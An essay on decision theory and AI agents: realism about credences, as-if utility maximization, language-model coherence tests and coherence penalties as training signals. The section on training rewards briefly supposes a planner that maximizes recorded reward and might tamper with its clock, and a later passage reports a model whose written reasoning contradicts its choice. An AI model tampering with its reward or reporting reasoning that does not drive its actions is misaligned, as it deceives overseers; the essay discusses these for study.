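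In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when only the medium and small apples are left. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest might be following a rule of politeness, or might have complicated preferences about apples and what remains for others. Both explanations fit the choices, but what the guest says or does elsewhere could favour one of them. So there may be a fact about which explanation is right even if choices don't settle it.

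This is convincing about the guest, but the general argument is less helpful for a particular machine. Even if economists' best theories refer to credences, a given program may not contain any. If a program looks up its choices in a list, that list may be the best theory of the program.

Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that psychologically real credences and utilities are preferable for describing agents, but that norms can't do without the behavioural interpretation. An example gives good reason to think that the axioms alone don't support a norm about psychologically real utilities. Suppose an agent's desires for three outcomes have strengths 0, 4 and 10, and it prefers the middle outcome to a coin toss between the other two. The toss has a higher average strength of desire, 5 against 4. But the agent can still satisfy every axiom, for example by maximizing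 the expected square root of the strength, which is 2 for the middle outcome and about 1.58 for the toss. Anyone who thinks the agent should maximize the average strength therefore needs an argument beyond the axioms.

### One set of preferences, several accounts

An agent that satisfies the axioms can be represented as having credences of a certain kind. Concluding that it really has them requires a further premise, which Briggs (2014) calls the Reality Condition in the lecture handout *Day 2*. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, challenged this premise by showing that the same preferences also fit credences that break the laws of probability.

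The walker thinks rain is 60% likely and assigns utility 5 to taking the umbrella, 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry with free hands. Zynda's alternative replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that credences run from 1 to 10. The credences in rain and no rain are then 6.4 and 4.6, which add up to 11, more than the credence of 10 given to a certainty. To compensate, the agent now maximizes the sum of (b − 1) × utility. This is always nine times the expected utility, so the preferences stay the same.

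The last row of the table shows another alternative, in which the walker has a credence of 0.5 in rain, but every utility is 1.2 times as large if it rains and 0.8 times as large if it doesn't.

| Account of the walker | Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Value of taking umbrella | Value of leaving umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Zynda's | 6.4 | 4.6 | 45 | 36 |
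| Utilities depend on the weather | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft paper, argues that Zynda's version describes the same psychology as the standard account in a different notation. Similarly, we could measure length on a scale where the length of a whole is the product of the lengths of its parts, if we rewrote the laws of physics to match. Two theories describe the same psychology if each quantity in the first can be converted into its counterpart in the second, separately from the others, without changing how the quantities determine preferences. The third account fails this test because it gives two utilities to an outcome that has only one in the standard account. It describes a different walker, who thinks rain is as likely as not but cares more about what happens when it rains.

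This seems right, so Zynda's own example is less damaging to realism than the third account is. We can't tell from the walker's preferences alone whether the credence in rain is 0.6 or 0.5.

### A stored table and a planner

A delivery van can take a bridge or a ring road. The bridge takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, and the ring road always takes 35. If the chance of a jam is p, the bridge takes 20 + 40p minutes on average.

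| Day | Chance of a jam | Expected minutes by bridge | Faster road on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 | 40 | Ring road |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | 28 | Bridge |
| Wednesday | 0.1 | 24 | Bridge |
| Thursday | 0.3 | 32 | Bridge |
| Friday | 0.6 | 44 | Ring road |

One program stores the last column and looks up the day. Another, the planner, stores the chances and travel times and calculates the averages every morning. A test on all five days can't distinguish them. Both act as if they were maximizing expected utility, with each minute of travel lowering utility by 1.

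Then roadworks lengthen the ring road trip to 45 minutes, and the company sends both programs the new time. The planner now sends the van over the bridge every day. The program with the stored table does not use the new time, so it still sends the van by the ring road on Mondays and Fridays, which loses an average of 5 minutes on Mondays and 1 minute on Fridays.

An observer who sees only the choices can still fit an expected utility model to the table. The original choices showed only that the van's "credence" in a jam on Monday was above 0.375. If that credence is 0.7 on both Mondays and Fridays, the expected time over the bridge is 48 minutes, and the ring road is still the better choice. But if the roadworks get worse and the ring road takes 70 minutes, no credence can explain choosing it, because the bridge never takes more than 60. The observer then has to change the utility function,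 perhaps by adding a preference for the ring road on Mondays and Fridays.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Changes like this can rescue the model from any evidence. A history is a complete record of everything that the agent observes and does. For any program that doesn't randomize, define

u(h) = 1 if every act in history h is the one the program would choose at that point, and 0 otherwise

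The program always gets utility 1, the highest possible, whatever the environment does, so it maximizes expected utility even if it trades in circles and loses a penny each time. It still does so under a utility function that gives every history the same value, because every act then maximizes expected utility. The axioms also concern preferences between lotteries over histories, but the agent's behaviour reveals almost none of these, so an observer can fill them in to satisfy the axioms.

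The claim that an agent maximizes expected utility has content only if something restricts the utility function. If a van's utility may depend only on travel time, with shorter trips better, the model rules out taking a 70-minute road when the alternative never takes more than 60. The function must also stay the same across problems, because otherwise any unexpected choice could be explained as a change of taste.

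Simplicity is another useful restriction. The function u(h) contains a full copy of the program, so it is no shorter than a description of the program. For five days and one set of travel times, the planner's model isn't shorter than a list of its choices either. But if the ring road can take any of 40 times, a complete list has 200 entries, while the planner's model still needs only five probabilities and the two times for the bridge. A short model that fits many choices can be wrong about new ones, so predicting them correctly is evidence for it.

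These restrictions come from what one knows about the agent, not from the axioms. Even if the threat of exploitation pushed advanced agents to satisfy the axioms, this alone wouldn't show that they would seek resources or resist being shut down, because some utility functions are highest when the agent shuts itself down.

### What changes for a bounded machine

On the as-if reading, limits on computing matter only if they change the agent's choices, so the stored table is not defective for calculating nothing, as long as it picks the right road. But tables quickly become too large to store. If situations differ in 300 yes-or-no features, a complete table needs 2³⁰⁰ entries. An agent that chooses well in far more situations than it could store must be computing at least some of its choices.

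However, it need not calculate expected utilities. If the ring road takes r minutes, a third program could take the bridge whenever p is below (r − 20)/40. This program makes the same choices as the planner for every p and r, apart from ties, but never calculates an expected travel time. So two programs can agree on every problem of this kind and still use different procedures. A realist can still hold that the third program has credences, since it stores the chance of a jam and uses it to choose.

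A utility function doesn't supply a complete procedure for comparing lotteries. MacIver, in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes an agent can always settle such comparisons. A program that can only approximate the resulting utilities more and more closely can't always do so, because it can't confirm that two lotteries have equal utility.

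As advice, the procedural reading may also be wrong. Suppose the planner's calculation delays the van by two minutes every morning, or ten minutes a week. Before the roadworks, calculating gains nothing over using the table. When the ring road takes 45 minutes, the planner saves only six minutes a week on the road, so the table is still better. At 70 minutes, it saves 56 minutes a week, which is clearly worth the delay. Whether an agent should calculate therefore depends on the resources calculating takes and the problems the agent will face, and the axioms specify neither.

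### Looking inside the program

Dietrich and List point out that the evidence available to a science can grow, as it did with better microscopes. With a program, anyone with access to the code can look for the states that a realist believes in and change them. The planner, unlike the table, stores a probability of a jam on Monday. If an engineer lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected time by bridge falls to 32 minutes and the van switches to the bridge.

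Neural networks are harder to inspect because their internal numbers have no labels. Researchers could look for a pattern of activity that rises and falls with the chance of a jam, then alter it and see whether the network's choice changes when the pattern corresponds to a chance of about 0.375. They need to alter the pattern because the network may not use it to choose. Similarly, a program's written calculation of expected utilities shows how it decides only if its choice depends on that calculation.

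Inspection can also distinguish between accounts that fit the same preferences. If the walker were a program, one could check whether it uses 0.6 or 0.5 as the probability of rain, for instance when it issues a forecast. But a program that stores 6.4 and subtracts 1 before multiplying would differ from the standard account only in the scale it uses.

Inspecting the planner may support both sides of the dispute. Its probabilities and travel times are real states that cause its choices, as Dietrich and List would expect. But it computes each comparison between detailed options when needed instead of storing a preference for every pair, which fits Thoma's view that such preferences only redescribe choices.

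### Why a training reward is not the agent's utility function

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training process uses to adjust a program. Suppose the company trains the van's program by having it try both roads many times on each weekday, with a reward that falls by 1 for every minute of travel. This training could produce the stored table. The reward determined every entry, but the table contains nothing about travel time, and changing the reward afterwards has no effect unless training resumes.

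Training could also produce a planner with a different goal. Suppose the van burns a litre of fuel every 20 minutes, so a trip takes 1 litre over a clear bridge, 3 over a jammed one and 1.75 by the ring road. A planner that minimizes expected fuel makes the best choice for travel time on all five days, and so earns the highest possible expected reward. If a ten-minute wait with the engine off then lengthens the ring road trip to 45 minutes, this planner still takes the ring road on Mondays and Fridays, because the bridge would use an average of 2 and 2.2 litres on those days. It makes the same choices as the table, but for a different reason. If the ring road trip used 2.5 litres, the fuel planner would switch to the bridge and the table would not.

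Another planner might maximize the recorded reward itself. Like the first planner, it would choose the faster road as long as the record was accurate, but it might tamper with the clock if it had the chance.

The reward need not be the utility function on the as-if reading either, because training may stop before the program's choices maximize the reward. To find out what, if anything, a trained program maximizes, designers have to test it in cases where travel time, fuel and recorded reward favour different choices, or find the quantity inside it that determines which road it takes.

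## How far language models satisfy the axioms

Researchers have mostly tested language models by asking them to choose between two outcomes at a time, collecting thousands of choices, and looking for a utility function that fits. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They found that larger models came closer to satisfying the axioms. Later studies used other tests and found more violations.

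### Utilities fitted to forced choices

The models had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues presented pairs in both orders, counted how often a model picked each outcome, and fitted utilities that vary randomly from one choice to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

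The function Φ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%.

In larger models, fitted utilities better predicted choices left out of the fitting, and the utilities of lotteries came closer to the expected utilities of their prizes. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin toss. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

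The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence as a proxy, meaning how far its choices are from an even split. But completeness permits indifference, so a model that is indifferent between many outcomes satisfies the axiom but gets a low score. A model with preferential gaps violates the axiom, yet it gets a high score if it always resolves each gap the same way.

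A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either. Suppose a model chooses like the collector with a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. We can represent its choices by assigning the egg an average utility of 0 and the egg with the dollar 0.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the album 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then predicts that the model picks the album over the egg 52% of the time and over the egg with the dollar 48% of the time, but almost always picks the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. The gap therefore looks like random variation in the album's utility.

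### Making an option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the same study and wrote better and worse versions of each. They kept 100 "ladders" of seven versions that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked in the intended order. The tested models then compared each version with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. A better version should win against a given statement at least as often as a worse one. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a sequence of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 sequences. Its score is the share of them in which the win rate never falls as the versions improve. In the table, "reasoning" means that the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

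| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When these models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 94% to 99% of the time. They can therefore tell which version is better, but their comparisons of those versions with other statements often don't reflect it. The failures also cluster by subject. With reasoning, the average score was 89% for statements about life and species, but 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Random errors alone would be unlikely to produce such a large difference.

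The score is a strict test of transitivity, because a fall from 50% to 48% fails the whole sequence even though it creates no cycle. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through the first stage of training scored 10.1%, although a curve that never changes direction fits its win rates almost perfectly. The score can also be too lenient, because a model that always picks the ladder statement, whichever version it sees, never shows a fall. Claude Opus 4.6's average win rates were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect that it responded little to the changes.

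### One test for each axiom

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms separately and allowed the answer "Indifferent":

- Completeness: the model chooses twice between options such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, with the order swapped. It fails if its choice changes or if it declares the options incomparable.
- Transitivity: the model compares all three pairs from a set of three options, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs a life, and a silence that costs a life.
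- Continuity: the model chooses between $20 for certain and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, with p rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. It should switch only once.
- Independence: the model chooses between two lotteries, then between mixtures of each with the same third lottery. Its preference should stay the same.

In several model families, models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. However, the continuity and independence tests may not measure the models' own preferences, because the prompt told the model to maximize its monetary gain. The lottery in the continuity test is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, so the correct answer changes at p = 50%, and a model that passes has shown that it can follow the instruction and do this arithmetic.

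Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that no finite set of questions can refute continuity. The probability that makes the agent indifferent might lie between two of those tested. The completeness test also can't detect a gap in the model's preferences if the model answers "Indifferent" in both orders.

A model's written reasoning does not always match its choice. In one transcript that Tak and colleagues published, a Qwen3 model had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

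### Preferences in token probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the model must answer "A" or "B", these probabilities show how strongly it favours each option. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. The models had to answer without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities directly from the seven models with public weights and estimated them for the five proprietary ones, mostly from repeated answers.

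All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts, in every such comparison. Transitivity held in 86% to 100% of the triples that tested it. The models did much worse when only the presentation changed. One test offered two identical portfolios and scored 1 if both labels were equally likely, and 0 if the model always picked the same label. Another added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, and scored 1 if the odds between the first two stayed the same. (Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.)

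| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Worse portfolio added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |

Neither of the last two columns directly measures a violation of the expected utility axioms. An agent that is indifferent between two identical portfolios can always take the first without violating them. The axioms also don't constrain the odds of choosing one portfolio over another. If adding a worse portfolio raises the better original portfolio's share of choices between the original two from 90% to 99%, the ranking stays the same, but the score is only 0.17.

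Position can still affect choices between different portfolios. Suppose a model's slight preference for X over Y adds 1 to the log odds of choosing X, while being listed first adds 3 to the log odds of choosing either option. The model then picks X 98% of the time when X comes first, and Y 88% of the time when Y comes first. Buchanan and Foster average the two orders to remove the effect of position, so their transitivity test would record a preference for X. Mazeika and colleagues also combine both orders. Combining the orders is a reasonable way to find what a model favours overall, but a user who asks once sees only one order, so the model's choices may be less consistent than the scores suggest.

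Small changes in wording also affect the scores. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios in a compact table, Ministral 3 (8B)'s score for identical portfolios rose from 0.09 to 0.72. A different rewording lowered Gemma 2 (9B)'s score from 0.80 to 0.17.

Roles can have a similar effect. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models told to act mildly afraid never gambled. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods almost without contradiction. Cutting the budgets by 0.3% in the analysis would, on average, have removed every conflict between its choices. Andrews also cites a 2025 study in which giving models roles such as "economist" made such choices substantially less consistent. A model that plays a frightened person should choose differently from one that doesn't, so Andrews suggests testing consistency within a single role.

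### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a fitted utility describes a model's goals, the model should put more effort into achieving outcomes with higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and accuracy was at least 0.889 for every model and subject.

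The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each task, a model produced one text for an outcome it ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low. Three other models judged which text was better without knowing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 pairs of texts.

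| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The second row shows that the models could have written better texts, and the third shows that a stated consequence can affect quality. The models may have doubted that the sponsor would pay, or their choices may express a judgment about which outcome is better without giving them a reason to work for it. Neither explanation implies that a model violated an axiom. But a utility function that predicts 94% of a model's choices between outcomes evidently doesn't predict how well the model will work to bring one about.

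### Dutch books against forecasts

No choice of utility function can explain away contradictory forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability that the return would fall in each combination of ranges, except none or all of them. Each model answered the resulting 14 questions for each of 100 cases, with every question in a separate conversation. They then used a linear program to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. Nobody can place these bets with the models, so the profit only measures incoherence.

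In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock, but 0.8167 to the combined range. A bettor trading at these probabilities who buys a third of a bet on each range and sells a third of a bet on the combined range gains about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

The average profit ranged from 0.2% of the stakes for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. An agent that gives rain and no rain a probability of 70% each would lose about the same share as Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

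Andrews and Sarkar varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Its answers were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when users added irrelevant remarks, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning. Incoherence increased most, up to about tenfold, after remarks such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Averaging five answers to each question helped only slightly, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. But when it answered all 14 questions at once, the incoherence almost disappeared.

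*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that models' credences frequently broke the probability axioms when compared across conversations, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. Within a conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and make the next one agree with them. Whether it counts as coherent therefore depends on whether one treats each conversation as a separate agent. For a company whose customers all consult the same model separately, coherence across conversations is what matters.

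Coherent answers at one time also don't guarantee that a model will update its beliefs correctly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models that don't reason before answering fail to update accurately by Bayes' rule, even in a simple case with an exact solution. A coherent agent's present credence must also equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that now gives rain a 50% chance, but expects to move to either 70% or 40% with equal probability, violates this condition because the average is 55%. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models violated the condition in controlled experiments.

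### From inconsistency to exploitation

Inconsistencies like these can make a model lose money if it acts on its answers. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) observed that Dutch books and money pumps work directly against language models, because the models' probabilities are incoherent and their preferences intransitive. In an earlier example from *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it failed to recognize that some sentences had the same meaning.

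Tak and colleagues found another way that models could be exploited, though they didn't present it as one. They asked models for the most they would pay for items such as a mug, and for the least they would accept to sell them. People usually demand more to sell an item than they would pay for it, but every model tested did the reverse on average. If a model would pay $12 for a mug and sell it for $10, a trader can sell it the mug, buy it back, and gain $2 each time. This works only if the model acts on its stated prices and doesn't detect the pattern.

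### Do more capable models comply better?

The evidence is strongest for simple comparisons and logical relations. Besides the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites two studies in which larger models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones, and a 2023 result that showed no such improvement in consistency with Bayes' theorem. One of the two studies, by Paleka and colleagues (2025), checked whether related forecasts, such as those for an event and its negation, were consistent. Andrews reports that the study found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar also found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models.

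Neither size nor recency reliably predicts compliance with the axioms. In the ladder test, GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored about the same as the much smaller Llama 3.1 (8B) without reasoning. The most coherent forecaster, GPT-OSS-120B, dates from August 2025 and outperformed the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. These comparisons don't isolate the effects of size and recency, because small models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones, and Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting. Reasoning has a more consistent effect. It raised the scores of five of the six models in the ladder table, and Tak and colleagues found a similar benefit.

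These results support only part of the prediction that advanced agents will look like expected utility maximizers. Yudkowsky expected that a machine far more capable than people might make only mistakes that people can't detect. People can detect mistakes in the models tested so far with 14 questions and a linear program. The results fit better with the weaker prediction that pressure mainly removes inconsistencies that often do harm. The models in Buchanan and Foster's study never favoured a portfolio that was worse in both respects, but most of them chose between identical portfolios largely by position, which does no harm. Contradictory forecasts in separate conversations could lose a model money, but only if someone bets against it.

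## Using the axioms as a training signal

Developers usually need the right answer or a person's rating to correct a model, but they can detect contradictions without either. If a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 70%, the model has made an error whatever the weather turns out to be. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes that developers measure such contradictions and train models to reduce them.

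### Theorems for a finite set of answers

Savage's theorem is a poor basis for a training signal because it concerns preferences between all possible acts, while a developer has only a finite number of answers from a model. Andrews therefore uses theorems about finite data. Each gives a test that a set of answers passes if and only if some probability function, some utility function, or a pair of the two could have produced them. If a model's answers pass one of Andrews's tests, no further test of the same answers can show that they violate that standard of rationality. Most benchmarks check only selected rules, so a model can pass them and still be incoherent.

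Training works by small adjustments, so it needs a measure of how badly a model fails. Andrews gives each theorem a penalty that is zero when the answers pass and grows with the size of the failure.

The first penalty is the largest sure loss, which Andrews and Sarkar measured in 15 models:

L(p) = max over b of min over j of Σ bᵢ(Eᵢ(ωⱼ) − pᵢ), where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is a bettor's stake on that event, which is negative if the bettor bets against it. Eᵢ(ωⱼ) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ωⱼ and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the worst-case profit.

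This profit equals the smallest ε for which changing each probability by at most ε could make the model coherent. In the earlier stock example, the model's probability for the combined range was 0.0334 higher than the sum of its probabilities for the two parts. Lowering the combined probability and raising the other two by a third of that gap, about 0.011 each, removes the mismatch. The bettor's profit per dollar staked is also about 0.011.

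A computer can solve this linear program in time polynomial in the number of events and outcomes. But 30 unrelated yes-or-no events have about a billion possible outcomes, so developers would have to ask about small groups of related events.

### Purchases that contradict each other

The second penalty concerns choices without risk. The model gets a budget and the prices of several goods, and decides how much of each to buy. Suppose it makes these two purchases:

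| Prices of the two goods | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | 2 and 4 units | $10 | $8 |
| $2 and $1 | 4 and 2 units | $10 | $8 |

Each time, the agent could have bought the other bundle and had $2 left for more of either good. Each purchase therefore shows that it prefers the bundle it bought to the other one. If it had bought each bundle on the other occasion, it would have gotten the same goods for $16 instead of $20.

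The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases are free of such contradictions, including longer cycles, if and only if some utility function that increases with every good explains them all. Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how close purchases come to meeting this condition. To calculate it, we shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size and ignore any alternative that costs more than the shrunken budget. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, the contradiction remains as long as e is above 0.8, because both alternatives still cost less than the shrunken budgets, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

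The index can miss a contradiction when an alternative costs exactly as much as the chosen bundle. Suppose an agent buys 5 units of each of two goods when both cost $1, then 6 units of the first and 4 of the second when they cost $2 and $1. The second bundle would have cost exactly $10 on the first occasion, and the first would have cost $15 instead of $16 on the second. The choices conflict, but reducing the first budget by any amount makes the second bundle unaffordable, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that if the agent always spends its whole budget, drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem with probability 1.

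### Testing beliefs and preferences together

A model could pass both tests and still fail to act on its own probabilities. The third penalty uses a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito about agents that buy securities, each paying $1 in one state of the world. Suppose an agent makes these purchases:

| Budget | Price of $1 if it rains | Price of $1 if it stays dry | Payoff bought for rain | Payoff bought for dry |
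|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | $1 | $4 | $2 |
| $20 | $1 | $1 | $8 | $12 |

The two purchases pass the budget test because the agent could not have afforded the second portfolio on the first occasion. But an expected utility maximizer that doesn't seek risk buys a larger payoff for rain than for dry weather, when each unit of the rain payoff costs twice as much, only if it considers rain at least twice as likely. The second purchase implies that the agent considers dry weather at least as likely as rain, so no single probability of rain fits both purchases.

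The general test uses lists of comparisons between a larger payoff and a smaller one, in which each state and each purchase appears equally often on the larger and the smaller side. Each comparison gives a ratio, the price of the larger payoff divided by the price of the smaller. For every such list, the product of the ratios must not exceed 1. This limit holds because the probabilities cancel out in a balanced list, and an extra dollar is worth no more to such an agent when its payoff is already larger. In the example, the ratios are 2 for the first purchase and 1 for the second, so the product is 2 and the agent fails.

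To calculate the penalty, Andrews multiplies the larger payoff in each comparison by a fraction e and drops the comparison if the result is no longer larger than the other payoff. In the example, the comparison of $12 with $8 drops out when e falls to 2/3, so the penalty is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Andrews found no study that applied this test to a language model.

All three penalties are proposals for training, and Andrews reports no training experiment. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the sure-loss program as a reward for whole sets of answers, but haven't tried it. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally for training models on the relations between their answers. One of their formulas adds a weighted consistency score to an ordinary training objective.

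### Training that has made models more coherent

Several experiments have improved coherence by other means. For example, Betz and Richardson (2023) found in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that small language models gradually became more coherent when trained on texts they had generated themselves.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used reinforcement learning to train the model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. The reward depended on whether each answer was right and how well the stated probability fitted the outcome. Nothing rewarded consistency between answers. They then measured how much an adversary could be sure to gain from contradictions between related forecasts:

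| Related forecasts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Two events and their conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| An event and its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| An event and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The average fell by 15% in the detailed results, but the main text gives an improvement of 44%. Contradictions between an event and its negation became worse, which is possible because the reward scored each question separately.

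Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate a program that updates by Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which one the user wanted. It had to infer from these choices how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version of each model trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, and another trained on the flights the user wanted. The table shows how often the models recommended the right flight after five rounds.

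| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program itself reached 81%. Its early recommendations were often wrong, but each was the best guess from the evidence so far. The correct answer in the first round, by contrast, depends on preferences the model can't yet know. The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and products. This method doesn't need the correct answers as training targets, but the task must be simple enough for someone to write the Bayesian program.

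*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of the Gemma models to see whether they had learned more than imitation. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations made the same choice as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. It also encoded more accurate beliefs about the user, and altering these beliefs partly changed its recommendations. The other model did not use all the information in its beliefs when making recommendations. Giving it the first model's beliefs made it more Bayesian, but not as Bayesian as the first model. Training on Bayesian recommendations therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and its use of them.

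### Training against a limited bettor

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes and tests training against Dutch books. The paper first explains why learning to predict text can produce incoherence. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and 70% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 30% of those who deny it. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. Someone who sells the predictor a $1 bet on the claim for 70 cents and buys it back for 30 gains 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data doesn't help, because these probabilities are correct predictions of what the authors would write.

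Checking coherence across many statements is NP-hard, so Dragonevskiy limits the bettor to a few related statements at a time. (Logical induction limits its traders' computing time for a similar reason.) In the main experiment, the bettor could exploit a statement and its negation, or the same statement in two question formats. The training loss had three parts:

loss = error on known facts + 0.3 × bettor's profit + 0.5 × (p − t)²

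The last part, the anchor, compares the model's credence p with the truth value t for statements in the bets whose truth is known. The table shows the bettor's profit per unit staked on new statements, using the median for negations and the mean for formats. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | Statement and negation | Same statement in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Known facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
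| Known facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Known facts, anchor and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The improvement across formats came entirely from training against the bettor. On negations, the anchor alone cut the bettor's profit by more than half, and training against the bettor removed almost all of the rest. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with both the anchor and the bettor and 83.2% with neither. A second model family, Phi-3.5, gave similar results.

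The version that worked needed the anchor, and therefore some labelled answers. In an earlier experiment with a bettor but no anchor, two of the four runs ended with coherent but useless credences. These were either all 0.5 or extreme values that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Even with the anchor, one of four runs collapsed on a larger 7B model, although four further runs with adjusted weights did not.

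### Whether coherence is worth training for

Coherence penalties are useful where nobody can check accuracy yet. Andrews and Sarkar computed theirs for stock returns ten years ahead. In their main test, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but this doesn't show that removing contradictions improves accuracy, since better models may do better at both. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) tested this more directly by adjusting forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction at a time. The forecasts became more consistent in that way, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent in other ways.

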